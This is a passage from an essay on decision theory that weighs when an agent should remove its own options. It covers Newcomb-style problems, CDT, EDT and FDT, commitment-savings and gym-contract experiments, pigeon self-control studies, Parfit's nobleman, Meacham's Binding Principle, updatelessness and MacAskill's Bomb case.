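| Effect if the agent still uses CDT at noon | Works | Fails | Fails |

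## When removing an option is worth its price

Before removing an option, an agent should consider both the good and the harm its later self might do with it. If the agent drops the second box into a lake, for example, the box will stay there even if the agent later needs the $1,000.

### A rough calculation

Imagine a saver who could lock up her money until December. The figures here are only an illustration.

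| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *q* | Chance that her later self would misuse the option, by withdrawing money for something she now considers a waste | 0.6 |
| *b* | Loss she avoids by preventing this | 50 |
| *r* | Chance that withdrawing money turns out to be right, for example because her roof collapses | 0.1 |
| *l* | Loss if she then can't withdraw it | 100 or 400 |
| *s* | Chance that the lock holds | 0.9 |
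| *c* | Cost of the lock | 5 |

If the lock holds, she avoids an average loss of *qb* and suffers an average loss of *rl*. If it fails, she is where she would have been without it. She pays *c* either way, so she should lock up the money if

*s*(*qb* − *rl*) > *c*.

With *l* at 100, the left side is 0.9 × (30 − 10) = 18. This is more than 5, so she should use the lock. With *l* at 400, it is 0.9 × (30 − 40) = −9, so she should refuse the lock even if it is free, and a more reliable lock would be worse. She should use the lock only if *l* is below about 244. Misuse is six times as likely as an emergency in both cases, but a winter without a roof can do far more harm than one wasteful withdrawal.

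Dropping the second box before the prediction is a special case in which *s* is the chance that the predictor notices. A two-boxer will take the box if it can, so *q* is 1, and if it has no special need for the $1,000, *r* is 0. Few real cases are this extreme, because most options are sometimes useful.

The formula assumes that the lock is as likely to hold in an emergency as against misuse, but a good lock would open more readily in an emergency. Suppose the bank releases the money to anyone who brings a builder's report on a collapsed roof. The lock might still stop misuse nine times in ten while blocking a justified withdrawal only two times in ten. Even with *l* at 400, the saver avoids a loss of 0.9 × 30 = 27 from misuse and loses 0.2 × 40 = 8 from blocked withdrawals, which leaves her 14 ahead after she pays for the lock.

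### The value of keeping options open

The term *rl* is the value lost by giving up flexibility, the subject of Kreps's 1979 theorem. Suppose a diner is equally likely to want fish or curry tomorrow, and a dish is worth 10 to her if she wants it and 4 if she doesn't. A restaurant that serves only one of them is worth 7 to her on average, while one that serves both is worth 10.

Kreps's theorem rests on two conditions. First, adding items to a menu never makes it worse. Second, if adding certain items to a menu brings no benefit, then adding them to a larger menu that includes the first brings no benefit either. He proved that a person's ranking of a finite set of menus meets both conditions exactly when she ranks them as if by the formula

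value of A = Σ *p*ₖ × max *u*ₖ(x) over the items x in A,

where each *u*ₖ is a set of tastes she might turn out to have and *p*ₖ is its probability. Someone who expects temptation violates the first condition.

*On the Optimality of Mental Accounting* (2026) models both a gain from commitment and this kind of loss. A consumer can fix separate budgets for two kinds of goods before she knows which she will value more. Fixed budgets protect her from a seller's markup, but they also prevent her from moving money to the better purchase. Commitment is worth more to her when the seller has more market power, and less when the values of the two purchases are likely to differ widely.

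Flexibility can also be valuable to someone whose tastes are settled but who expects to learn about the world, a motive that *Scrutiny and Conservatism* distinguishes from uncertain tastes. The statistician I. J. Good proved the main result about this in 1967. His theorem holds that free information can't lower the expected utility of an agent that will use it to maximise expected utility. The proof has three steps:

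1. Find the act that looks best now, and call its expected utility *V*.
2. Whatever the agent learns, it could still choose that act. Averaged over everything it might learn, the act is still worth *V*, because the agent's present probabilities are the average of those it expects to have later.
3. After each possible discovery, the best act is at least as good as the original one. The average with the information is therefore at least *V*, and it is higher if some discovery would make a different act better.

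Suppose the saver could put her money into her brother's taxi, with a 10% chance of gaining 100 and a 90% chance of losing 50. On average she would lose 35, so she declines. If she could find out for free how the business will do, she would invest only in the good case and gain 10 on average, which is also the value of *rl* in the first example. If she has locked up her money, the information is worth nothing to her.

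The theorem therefore gives an agent a reason to wait, but only under certain assumptions. Learning must require no time, money or other sacrifice. The agent must revise its probabilities correctly, expect to do so, and use its current utilities when it chooses later. Learning must not change the outcomes of the acts, and the probabilities of the facts must not depend on which act the agent chooses.

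Ulysses can't rely on the theorem, because the song will change what he wants. Schelling's negotiator who benefits from being unreachable can't either, because the other side responds to what he knows. The last assumption fails for an EDT agent in Newcomb's problem. If someone told the agent what was in the opaque box, it would take both boxes whatever it heard, and it would expect the predictor to have foreseen this. If the predictor is 99% accurate, the agent would pay up to $979,000 to avoid being told. An agent for which all the assumptions hold has no reason of this kind to remove an option, and should keep it unless keeping it is expensive.

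### Pigeons that shut out a later choice

In *Commitment, Choice and Self-Control*, Rachlin and Green (1972) gave pigeons the chance to remove an option. The pigeons first chose between two seconds of access to grain at once and four seconds of access after a four-second delay, and they invariably took the small, immediate reward. Rachlin and Green then added an earlier choice between two alternatives, each starting with a wait of *T* seconds. After the wait, one alternative offered the same two rewards and the other offered only the large one. The pigeons kept both options open and later took the small reward when *T* was short, but they chose the alternative with only the large reward when *T* was long.

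A common discounting formula, which divides the size of a reward by one plus its delay, predicts this switch. With delays in seconds, the immediate reward is worth 2 and the larger one is worth 4/5, or 0.8. With *T* seconds still to go, the values are 2/(1 + *T*) and 4/(5 + *T*), so the larger reward is worth more when *T* is above 3. The actual switching point depends on how steeply a bird discounts.

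In Rachlin and Green's experiment, a pigeon had to take one of the two paths. In *Impulse Control in Pigeons*, Ainslie (1974) gave birds a small immediate reward for pecking a key and a larger, later reward for leaving it alone. Some pigeons pecked a key whose only effect was to stop them from pecking the tempting one later. According to Ainslie's website, Picoeconomics, only a minority learned this, but they learned it robustly.

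It isn't clear that such a bird knows what it would otherwise do. In *Don't Let Me Do That!* (2012), Kurth-Nelson and Redish show that precommitment can arise without foresight in a model made of many simple learners, each with its own constant discount rate. Averaging their valuations produces preference reversals, even though no single learner reverses its preferences. Suppose one learner keeps 95% of a reward's value for each day of delay and another keeps only 20%. On average, they value a treat of 10 today above a treat of 15 tomorrow, by 10 to about 8.6. Five days earlier, they value the larger treat more, by about 5.5 to 3.9. An animal offered a choice at that point can pick an option that leads only to the larger treat because that option has the higher value. It can therefore act like a sophisticated agent without predicting what it would later choose.

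The model also predicts that the most impulsive people will have the strongest preference for precommitment, provided they can commit well before the temptation arrives. Laboratory results with people partly fit this. In *Restricting Temptations*, volunteers chose a larger, later reward more often when they could commit to it in advance than when they had to rely on willpower, and those with the weakest willpower improved most. But the model's predictions depend heavily on how steeply a person discounts over long delays. Kurth-Nelson and Redish describe two people whose discounting looks nearly identical when summarised by a single number. If both were offered the chance to commit six days before choosing between $100 at once and $150 a day later, the model predicts that one would accept and the other would refuse.

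Pigeons will also choose a penalty, but this works less reliably than removing the option. In *Commitment using punishment*, Green and Rachlin (1996) replaced the restricted path with one that still offered the small reward but followed it with a long blackout. As the wait before the choice grew, pigeons increasingly preferred this path, which gave them a reason to hold out for the larger reward. Some occasionally took the small reward anyway and sat through the blackout, their least preferred outcome. They couldn't have done this on a path that led only to the large reward.

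### Locked savings accounts

*Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) describes the best-known trial with human savers. The researchers worked with a small rural bank in the Philippines, which offered 710 randomly chosen clients an account that blocked withdrawals until a date or a total that the client had set. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, so the restriction was its only distinctive feature. Even so, 202 clients (28.4%) opened one.

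The bank made exceptions for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, and required a hospital bill, a death certificate or an official document. These exceptions reduced the risk of leaving clients without money they badly needed, and nobody used them in the first six months. Most clients also paid a small fee for a locked money box. Only the bank had the key, but the box was easy to break.

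After a year, average savings had grown by 411 pesos more among clients assigned to receive the offer than in a control group. The difference was only about $8, but it was 81% of what they had saved before the trial. The average includes clients who turned the account down. Results also varied widely among those who opened one, as half of the accounts never received a deposit after the opening 100 pesos. The lock removed the option of spending money already in the account, but clients could still spend their money before depositing it.

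Clients who saved until a chosen date don't seem to have found the restriction oppressive. The owners of 109 of the 110 accounts that reached their date within the year left the money where it was. This is some evidence that they still agreed with their earlier plan, though people also leave money in accounts because they haven't got round to moving it.

The evidence that the offer increased saving is stronger than the evidence that the lock did. A third group of clients received a visit encouraging them to save in their existing accounts. The average difference in saving between this group and the clients offered the lock was too uncertain to rule out zero, though those offered the lock were about six percentage points more likely to have increased their savings at all. Clients also wrote down what they were saving for, most often a celebration such as Christmas. Ashraf and colleagues acknowledge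 that labelling money for a purpose may make people less willing to spend it on anything else.

Some evidence suggests that the account attracted people who needed it. Before the offer, the researchers asked clients to choose between a sum now and a larger one in a month, and between the same sums in six and seven months. Women who were impatient in the first choice but patient in the second were 15.8 percentage points more likely to open an account. Among men the difference was small and could easily have been due to chance. Demand for such products is common. J-PAL (2021), a research centre that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, reviewed twenty-one of them, and more than 20% of people accepted each one, though many didn't go on to use it.

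### Signing up for the wrong commitment

The saver in the first example has to estimate *q* herself, and she will get it wrong if she overestimates her self-control. In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) compared a locked account like the one Ashraf and colleagues studied with one that enforced regular deposits. All 913 people in her sample, who lived in low-income areas of the Philippines, were due to receive a savings plan and a free ordinary account. A quarter could also have the lock. Half could instead have an account with fixed instalments and a penalty, which they chose when they signed. Anyone who fell three deposits behind lost the penalty to charity.

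| | Instalments with a penalty | Locked account |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the offer | 27% | 42% |
| Average gain in savings over the control group, including those who declined | 429 pesos | 148 pesos |
| What happened to those who accepted | 45% completed their plan and 55% defaulted | 79% made no deposit after the first |

The penalty did almost three times as well as the lock on average savings. But more than half of the people who signed up for it paid between 150 and 300 pesos, about a day's wage, and most of them had saved little or nothing.

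Bad luck could explain some of these defaults, since a sensible saver may abandon her plan when she falls ill or loses her job, but it probably doesn't explain most of them. Emergencies would have made people drop out at a fairly steady rate. At the rate people reported in the survey, about 2.8% a week, about 3 of the 114 clients would have stopped straight after the opening deposit, but 35 did. John thinks many clients chose a penalty too weak to make them save, like Dean's diner with her $2 fine. Four-fifths of the clients chose the smallest penalty the bank allowed. Among people whose answers showed preference reversals, those who said they were rarely tempted tended to sign up more often than those who felt strongly tempted.

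With a penalty, a failed commitment costs more than *c*. If the commitment holds only 45% of the time, as it did for John's clients, the saver in the first example with *l* at 100 gains 0.45 × 20 − 5 = 4 on average before any fine. She pays the fine if she withdraws the money anyway, which happens with probability 0.55 × (0.6 + 0.1), or about 0.39. A fine above about 10 therefore makes signing a mistake, unless the larger fine also makes the commitment hold more often.

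The locked account was gentler but still risky. Clients who had promised to reach a certain total couldn't get their first deposit back unless they kept saving, and after about two years of inactivity the bank's fees would start to consume it. But some people made good use of even the harsher contract. Two-thirds of those who completed their instalments signed up again, although the second agreement wasn't financially binding.

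Economists have often assumed that anyone who pays to be restricted must know they have a self-control problem. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Who Chooses Commitment?* with 1,248 members of an American gym. Participants chose between $80 with no conditions and $80 only if they visited the gym at least a certain number of times in the next four weeks. The conditional offer can never pay more, so its only attraction is the pressure to exercise. Yet 64% preferred the conditional offer when the target was 8 visits, 49% when it was 12 and 32% when it was 16.

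The experiment also offered people $80 on condition that they visited the gym *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27% and 34% accepted, although such a contract has no obvious use for someone who struggles to get to the gym. In a later version of the paper, Carrera and colleagues report that about half of those who accepted a contract for more visits also accepted one for fewer. They ruled out simple confusion between the two offers, and attribute part of the demand to errors people make when they judge an unfamiliar incentive.

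Some participants saw their own past attendance and learned that the gym's members tend to overestimate how often they will go. They became more aware of their self-control problem and less willing to sign the contracts, perhaps because they realised they might miss the target and lose the $80. This agrees with John's finding that people who felt strongly tempted were more cautious, so refusing a commitment can be a sign of self-knowledge.

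People may still want to change their own behaviour even if their choice of contract is a poor measure of this. Someone who expects to visit 8 times should value an extra dollar per visit at $8. If she would give up more than $8 for it, she must also value the additional visits it will get her to make. By this measure, participants valued each extra visit by their future selves at between $1.78 and $3.00, but this value was unrelated to whether they chose a contract.

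Carrera and colleagues estimate that people who chose the contracts lost between about $8 and $19 each on average, depending on the target, after counting the benefits of exercise. Many missed their targets, and others put off their visits and then crammed them in at the end. Paying people for each visit would have increased exercise by the same amount more efficiently. These results are evidence against badly chosen penalties more than against removing options, since the contracts left people free to stay at home.

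More recent work suggests that many people who might benefit from a commitment don't ask for one. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) compared borrowers who had to follow a payment schedule with others who could choose one at no charge. Only 11% of those given the choice took it. In a list of fourteen earlier studies of commitments with penalties, the share who chose commitment ranged from 11% to 73%. The paper also cites work from 2019 in which people with the least consistent preferences were the least likely to want commitment. Such people may get help only from someone else, and the paper cites David Laibson's theory of how employers and others can build in restrictions that people need without advertising them.

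Even a small price can put people off removing an option. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) gave participants a choice between deciding now and deciding later. Most of those who faced no fee decided at once. A fee for deciding now led many to postpone, and it had a larger effect than a fee for postponing. In a study of heavy drinkers that John summarises, 49% chose to make their payments depend on a breath or blood alcohol test when this was free, and 32% did when it was costly.

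Demand for commitment can be high in other settings. Favara (2026), in *When choice matters*, reports that many participants in a Peruvian field experiment wanted to commit to healthy food, but warns that commitment devices can have uneven effects and need careful targeting. Suchy and Toussaert (2024), in *How Robust is Commitment Demand?*, planned to ask people about their meal preferences twice and by three methods, to see how much of the demand for commitment comes from unstable answers. Until such tests show how reliable that demand is, an agent's record in similar situations is a better guide to *q* than its wish to commit.

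### Which self should decide

The calculation measures *b* and *l* by the earlier self's values, which the agent may later no longer hold. Derek Parfit describes such a case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will inherit large estates in several years and intends to give them to the peasants. He fears that he will lose his ideals, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he no longer exists. In middle age, he asks her to revoke the document.

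Parfit thinks the wife might reasonably feel that her husband can't release her from the promise, because she made it to the young man, whom she may regard as a different self. But the older man has to live without the estates, and he may have good reasons for changing his mind. If the young man's ideals were admirable, that is a reason to give away the land no matter who owns it, but it doesn't show that earlier selves have authority over later ones.

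Someone who wants to count both selves can add the later self's loss to the calculation. Let *g* be what that self loses, by its own values, when it can't do what its predecessor regards as misuse. If both selves count equally, the condition becomes

*s*(*qb* − *rl* − *qg*) > *c*.

In the first example with *l* at 100, the lock is worth using only if *g* is below about 24. The saver's later self might lose less than this by missing a night out, but the nobleman's later self would lose a fortune.

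We can also ask whether the later self still shares the aims that the removal protects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats problems of choice over time as arising for agents with large-scale, ongoing concerns that their individual choices serve badly. Someone who spends her retirement savings on small indulgences may want a decent retirement the whole time. If so, her later self can see that a lock on the savings serves its own aims. The middle-aged nobleman may no longer want to help the peasants, in which case he can't see the document that way.

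Regret doesn't show which self was right, either. The encyclopedia describes Massimo, who cares more about future pleasures than past ones and can have a long massage early or a shorter one later. If he takes the long massage, then after it ends and before the shorter one would have started, he will wish he had waited. He will have had more pleasure overall, and will regret his choice only because that pleasure is in the past.

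Jon Elster became more doubtful about the authority of earlier selves. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), he had compared constitutions to Ulysses's ropes, as ways for a society to bind itself. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he conceded that this comparison was often misleading, partly because of the historian Jens Arup Seip's objection that in politics people try to bind others and never themselves. The framers of a constitution may want to tie the hands of their opponents or of later generations who had no say. They also often write in times of upheaval, when passion is more likely to affect their judgment than their successors'.

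The second point applies to individuals too, because people aren't always calm when they remove an option. Ulysses gave his orders before he heard the song, but someone might lock up all her savings in a burst of New Year enthusiasm, or sign an instalment plan because of a persuasive bank employee in her kitchen.

It would help to know whether the later self will change its mind because it is tempted or because it has learned something. One test is whether the earlier self would accept the later self's reason if it knew what the later self knows. The saver would agree in January that a collapsed roof justifies a withdrawal, but no fact about a new coat would persuade her to buy it. The nobleman might agree that the estates should stay whole if dividing them would cause a famine, but not because he will have grown used to a large house.

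This test works best when the later self learns facts that it could have explained to the earlier self. It gives the wrong answer in Verbeek's example of Mark, an eleven-year-old who would reject any reason a sixteen-year-old could offer for liking girls but still shouldn't bind himself to avoid them. Some changes of taste are part of growing up, and an earlier self can fail to appreciate them without being wiser. So it also matters whether the new outlook will last or will pass like a craving for social media.

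How an agent classifies a change of mind can reverse the result. In the first example, the saver's later self has a 60% chance of wanting to withdraw the money for misuse and a 10% chance of wanting it for good reasons. If we keep the 70% total and leave *l* at 100, the lock stops being worthwhile once good reasons make up more than about 28% of the cases. The nobleman, who is predicting himself over several decades, could easily be wrong by that much.

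He could have allowed for this by telling his wife to revoke the document only if she saw evidence that the gift would harm the peasants. The Philippine bank did much the same when it asked for a hospital bill, because a client can't produce one just by wanting her money back. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that leaves the $1,000 with a friend could tell the friend to return it only if the organisers confirm that the predictor broke down.

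## Whether needing to remove options is a fault in a theory

A two-boxer who pays up to $979,000 to remove a $1,000 box is paying to keep itself from following CDT at noon. If CDT's advice at noon is good, it is odd that someone who accepts the theory would pay so much to make that advice impossible to follow. The same complaint applies to EDT, since an EDT agent would pay as much before looking into transparent boxes.

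A decision theory is *self-recommending* if it ranks the way its followers make choices as one of the best available. Brian Skyrms asked in 1982 when theories have this property, and Meacham applies the question to CDT and EDT. He excuses three kinds of failure to be self-recommending. Someone who has seen a coin land heads, but will forget this before she can bet, would do better with the rule "always bet on heads". Someone who values everyone's happiness, but expects to care only about money later, would prefer a rule that keeps promoting happiness. An alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of a bar would do best to go and not drink, but should stay at home because she would probably drink if she went.

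In these cases the later self has lost information, changed its values or stopped following the theory. A two-boxer at eight expects that at noon it will remember everything, want the same money and follow CDT perfectly, yet it would still rather follow another rule at noon. Ulysses's need for ropes is no objection to his theory of choice, because the song changes what he wants. No such change happens to the two-boxer, so the fault must lie in either the theory or the situation.

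### Single choices and whole sequences

Arntzenius and colleagues blame the situation. They think Eve, who loses the Garden by taking every piece of Satan's apple, makes no mistake. She lacks the useful ability to bind herself, and they write that "certain situations exploit rational agents who are unable to self-bind".

One might answer that each of her choices is rational but the pattern is not. Arntzenius and colleagues discuss this idea with a story about Donald, who is in Purgatory. God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends one in Hell. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so he accepts. The next evening, God offers him two more days in Heaven if he first spends another day in Hell, and he accepts again. This happens every evening, so Donald spends eternity in Hell.

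Arntzenius and colleagues argue that a rule against the whole pattern of choices could never motivate anyone, because people face only one decision at a time. If each decision is rational, decision theory gives no further grounds for criticism. They say Donald's mistake is in his individual decisions, because he judges each deal without considering which later deals he will accept. Eve does consider her later choices, but taking another piece is still better for her whatever they are.

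The point about motivation is less decisive than it looks. A rule about sequences could require an agent to do its part now in the best sequence it can still complete, which would be advice about a present choice. But the rule would also require Eve to refuse a piece that she has every reason to want, judging by its effects. The disagreement is therefore about whether a choice can be right because of the plan it belongs to. Arntzenius and colleagues acknowledge the rival view, which they associate with Robert Stalnaker. On that view, Fred, who wins a prize only if he says "1" infinitely often, could be irrational for saying "0" every time even if no single answer was a mistake. Arntzenius and colleagues would fault him only if he could have formed an intention at the start and didn't.

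### The Binding Principle

Meacham generalises their defence into the *Binding Principle*: a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. He limits the principle to theories whose advice depends only on the agent's beliefs, values and available acts. Otherwise the principle would excuse a rule on which people should maximise expected utility if they can bind themselves and minimise it if they can't.

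The principle has an awkward consequence for CDT, which Arntzenius and colleagues accept. The best-known argument for EDT, called "why ain'cha rich?", is that both sides expect one-boxers to leave with $1,000,000 and two-boxers with $1,000. Allan Gibbard and William Harper replied for CDT that the predictor rewards irrationality. Meacham finds this reply consistent but unsatisfying, because an EDT agent will deny that an act reliably rewarded in advance can be irrational.

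A stronger reply would show that the same argument counts against EDT. Gibbard and Harper offered the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, in which EDT agents also take both boxes and usually find the first one empty. Frank Arntzenius offered the ten baseball games in which an infallible predictor announces whether each bet will win. The CDT agent can expect to finish $7 up and the EDT agent $7 down, because they sort the same payoffs differently:

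| | Yankees win | Red Sox win | Told that it will win | Told that it will lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | $1 | −$2 | $1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | $2 | $2 | −$1 |

The CDT agent ignores the announcement and uses the first two columns. The Yankees win 90% of games, so a bet on them is worth 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70 on average, and a bet on the Red Sox is worth −$0.70. The EDT agent uses the last two columns, where a bet on the Red Sox is better by $1 whatever it hears, so it bets on them, and in about nine games out of ten it hears that it will lose.

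An EDT agent that can bind itself avoids both bad results. Before the first announcement, it commits to betting on the Yankees, and before it looks, it commits to taking one box. By the Binding Principle, neither result counts against EDT.

CDT's bad result in Newcomb's problem doesn't always disappear in this way. If the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born, a CDT agent sees no reason to bind itself, so it gets $1,000 even though it could have bound itself. The Binding Principle therefore blocks the "why ain'cha rich?" objection to EDT but not to CDT.

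A causal theorist might look for a matching case against EDT, such as an agent born already knowing what is in the boxes. That agent will take both and may end up poor, however good it is at binding itself. Meacham answers that this agent never expected one-boxing to make it rich. The argument works only against agents who expect beforehand to do better with one choice and then make the other. It doesn't help to calculate the agent's prospects by supposing that the predictor has a 99.9% chance of success. If the agent doesn't know this chance, the case exploits its ignorance. If it does know, its beliefs about the boxes don't fit the chances it accepts, so the poor result is unsurprising.

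The only damage to CDT here is that its defenders lose one of their replies. They can still say that the one-boxers were lucky to find a million dollars and would have done even better by taking both boxes. But the principle protects CDT less than it seemed to. It also doesn't cover the buyer who pays on Monday to avoid Tuesday's offer, because a CDT buyer able to bind itself on Monday would commit to buying a box and lose money on average.

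### Coins and commitments

Meacham rejects the Binding Principle by comparing binding with tossing a coin. His main example starts from Gibbard and Harper's story of a man who has an appointment with Death. Death's book, written weeks ago from a very reliable prediction, names the city where the man will be tomorrow. If he goes to that city, he dies. As soon as he settles on Aleppo, he thinks Death is probably there, so Damascus looks better by CDT, and the reverse happens if he settles on Damascus.

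This instability needn't do any harm, since he has to go somewhere. But Reed Richter makes it harmful by putting the man halfway between the cities, an hour's walk from each. He is thirsty, and jackals will eat him if he is still in the desert in five hours. A CDT agent walks towards one city until he thinks Death is likely to be there, then turns round. He goes back and forth for about four hours before heading for the nearer city, and he can foresee this when he starts. If he could bind himself, he would pick a city and walk there.

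Tossing a coin to choose a city would also help, since it gives the man a 50% chance of survival if Death can't predict how it lands. A defender of CDT could therefore say that its troubles with instability don't count, because they arise only for agents who have no such coin. Meacham finds this implausible. A man with an unpredictable coin is in a different and much better situation, and giving him good advice doesn't excuse giving bad advice to a man without one. Omniscience would help too, but nobody thinks a theory can ignore everyone who isn't omniscient. Meacham says the same about binding. Pointing out that Eve would be fine if she could bind herself only shows that she would be fine in a different situation.

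He accepts the weaker principle that a bad result isn't a fault in any particular theory if no theory could avoid it without binding. But this doesn't protect CDT or EDT, because other theories do avoid the results in question.

The comparison with coins isn't exact. An unpredictable coin adds something new to the problem by raising the man's chance of survival from almost nothing to a half. Binding, as Meacham defines it, leads only to outcomes that the agent could have reached by following some strategy in the original problem. This makes the versions with and without binding more alike, but it doesn't help the Binding Principle. Eve can keep the Garden by refusing pieces of apple, which she is free to do without any special ability, so it is hard to blame her loss on the lack of one.

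A causal theorist has a better answer to the weaker principle. A theory on which Eve stays in the Garden must at some point require her to refuse a piece that, by her own beliefs, would leave her better off. That looks like a fault too, and a causal theorist may think it is the worse one. Meacham allows for this. His argument shows only that the bad results count against CDT and EDT, and he says that either might still be the best theory once everything is weighed.

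Schwarz is more sympathetic to the idea that ideally rational agents can bind themselves. He doesn't see the comparison with coins as a problem, because he has argued elsewhere that ideal agents can also randomise. He credits the claim about binding to Arntzenius and colleagues, although they deny that an agent who can't bind itself is less rational. If Schwarz is right, a two-boxer that needs a lake to get rid of the second box falls short of the ideal because it can't bind itself, not because it accepts CDT. But people who can't bind themselves still need advice, and we can judge a theory by the advice it gives them even if ideal agents can bind themselves.

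### Acting as if already committed

One of the theories that avoid these results is Meacham's own construction, *cohesive decision theory*. It evaluates complete strategies instead of single acts. With *c* for the agent's initial beliefs and *u* for its initial values, a strategy *S* is worth

Σ *c*(*w* given *S*) × *u*(*w*), summed over every way *w* that the world might be.

The agent then does whatever the best strategy prescribes for its present situation. These are the acts it would have bound itself to at the start, so it doesn't need to bind itself. It can still respond to evidence, because a strategy may prescribe different acts depending on what the agent learns. Meacham prefers to read "initial beliefs" as the beliefs the agent ought to have with no evidence, because he doesn't want to give special authority to an infant's opinions.

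Cohesive decision theory also has odd results. It implies that the alcoholic should go to the bar, because the best strategy is to go and not drink, even though she will probably drink. Possibilism similarly implies that Professor Procrastinate should accept a review she won't write. So a theory that eliminates one reason for removing options can fail to account for another good reason, such as the alcoholic's need to plan around a future self who probably won't follow the strategy.

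FDT gives similar advice in the transparent problem, where the agent leaves the $1,000 behind even after seeing the million. *Functional Decision Theory* defends this by appealing to precommitment. CDT and EDT agents would both commit themselves to one-boxing if they had advance notice of the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to commit oneself to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had. Commitment devices require foresight and often cost money, but an agent that acts this way gets the same benefit without the foresight or the expense.

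The weak step is the one from committing to acting. CDT recommends throwing the second box into a lake at eight because that can cause the predictor to fill the first box, and rejects leaving the $1,000 on the table at noon because that can't. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an agent can't be predictably disposed to one-box if it will take both boxes when the time comes. Their case rests mainly on results, since FDT agents usually find the first box full. They say it would be strange to hide books on decision theory from people one loves in case they adopted the correct theory and did worse. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, takes the same practical view and would use whichever theory gets the most utility until a better one turns up. This is a larger-scale version of the "why ain'cha rich?" argument and faces the same reply, as well as Schwarz's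 point that some demons might reward two-boxers.

FDT does have an advantage over EDT, because it doesn't recommend acting on every correlation. Suppose a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer. Only 1% of other people get the cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. On the standard reading, EDT advises against smoking because smoking is evidence of having the lesion. A CDT agent would commit in advance to one-boxing, but not to giving up smoking, because giving it up has no effect on the lesion. FDT also recommends one-boxing and smoking, because the predictor, unlike the lesion, is modelling the agent's decision.

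MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, work out what an agent has to change in order to act as it would have committed itself to act. Their diagrams represent the agent's act and the decision rule that produces it separately, with arrows from causes to effects. The rule influences both the act and the prediction. If *U* is utility, CDT chooses the act *d* that maximises

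E[*U* | do(act = *d*), observations],

while FDT chooses the rule *r* that maximises

E[*U* | do(rule = *r*)].

The term "do" means setting something from outside and following the effects. The two formulas differ in two ways, and in the transparent problem the agent needs both changes:

1. If it evaluates acts, changing the act leaves the rule as it was, and therefore the prediction too. Taking both boxes gains $1,000.
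2. If it evaluates rules but takes it as given that the first box is full, the prediction is already settled. A rule of taking both boxes again gains $1,000.
3. If it evaluates rules and doesn't take what it sees as given, a rule of one-boxing makes a full box likely, so it chooses that rule.

MacDermott and colleagues call this combination *updatelessness*. With a 99% accurate predictor, it raises the agent's expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,010, the same as Gauthier's procedure would bring.

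Updateless versions of CDT and EDT are also possible. The last column below shows what each theory recommends in a prisoners' dilemma against an exact copy.

| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Dilemma with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Inform |
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Inform |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
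| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

An agent that follows updateless CDT can therefore think about causes in the ordinary way without needing to drop the second box in the lake. FDT differs in the last column because it treats the copy's choice as a logical consequence of its own. This difference also matters if the predictor acted before the agent was born, since it is then hard to see how the agent's rule could cause the prediction in the ordinary sense.

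This advantage of FDT comes with a problem about evidence. Researchers could in principle test updateless CDT's assumptions by assigning rules at random to similar agents and recording what happened. MacDermott and colleagues say that nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how an FDT agent would find out what it needs to know. The agent has to ask what would happen if a fixed calculation gave a different answer, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call the lack of a good account of such questions their theory's main drawback. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz adds that an agent certain it follows FDT has to consider what would be true if FDT recommended two-boxing. Under that supposition, FDT would also have advised every other agent that follows it differently, so the supposition involves more than the $1,000 in front of this agent.

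### Bomb

An agent that doesn't take what it sees as given can knowingly choose something terrible. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill objects that FDT violates what he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that if you know exactly what each act will bring, you should choose the one that brings the most. One-boxing with the million in view violates this principle, as does paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker once the traveller has reached town. MacAskill's Bomb case makes violating it much harder to accept.

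The glitter bomb case is adapted from one by MacAskill, in which the Right box is empty but costs $100 to take. The long-dead predictor made its forecast by running a simulation of the agent. As before, it put a live bomb in the Left box only if it expected the agent to take Right, and its error rate is one in a trillion trillion. FDT recommends taking Left, even though the agent can see the bomb and will burn slowly to death.

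Judged in advance, "take Left" is the better rule unless burning to death is worse than losing $10²⁶, because it saves $100 almost every time. Even a CDT agent would pay nearly $100 to have the Right box removed before the predictor ran its simulation. The theories disagree only about what the agent should do after seeing the bomb.

*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* rejects the charge that this recommendation is bizarre. A common defence is that someone who sees the bomb has lost an excellent bet, and losing doesn't show that the bet was a mistake. But a gambler who has lost can't get the money back, whereas someone who sees the bomb can still walk away for $100. The comparison would be exact if the Right box had been removed. Removing an option is worth almost the same in advance as acting as though it had been removed, but only the second requires someone to choose to burn.

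*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* replies instead that the agent can't know whether it is real or the predictor's simulation. If it is the simulation, taking Left causes the predictor to leave the real Left box empty. As in Neal's argument about Newcomb's problem, the simulated agent then has a reason to take Left only if it cares what happens to the real agent. The simulated agent must also see a bomb, since otherwise any agent that sees one would know it is real.

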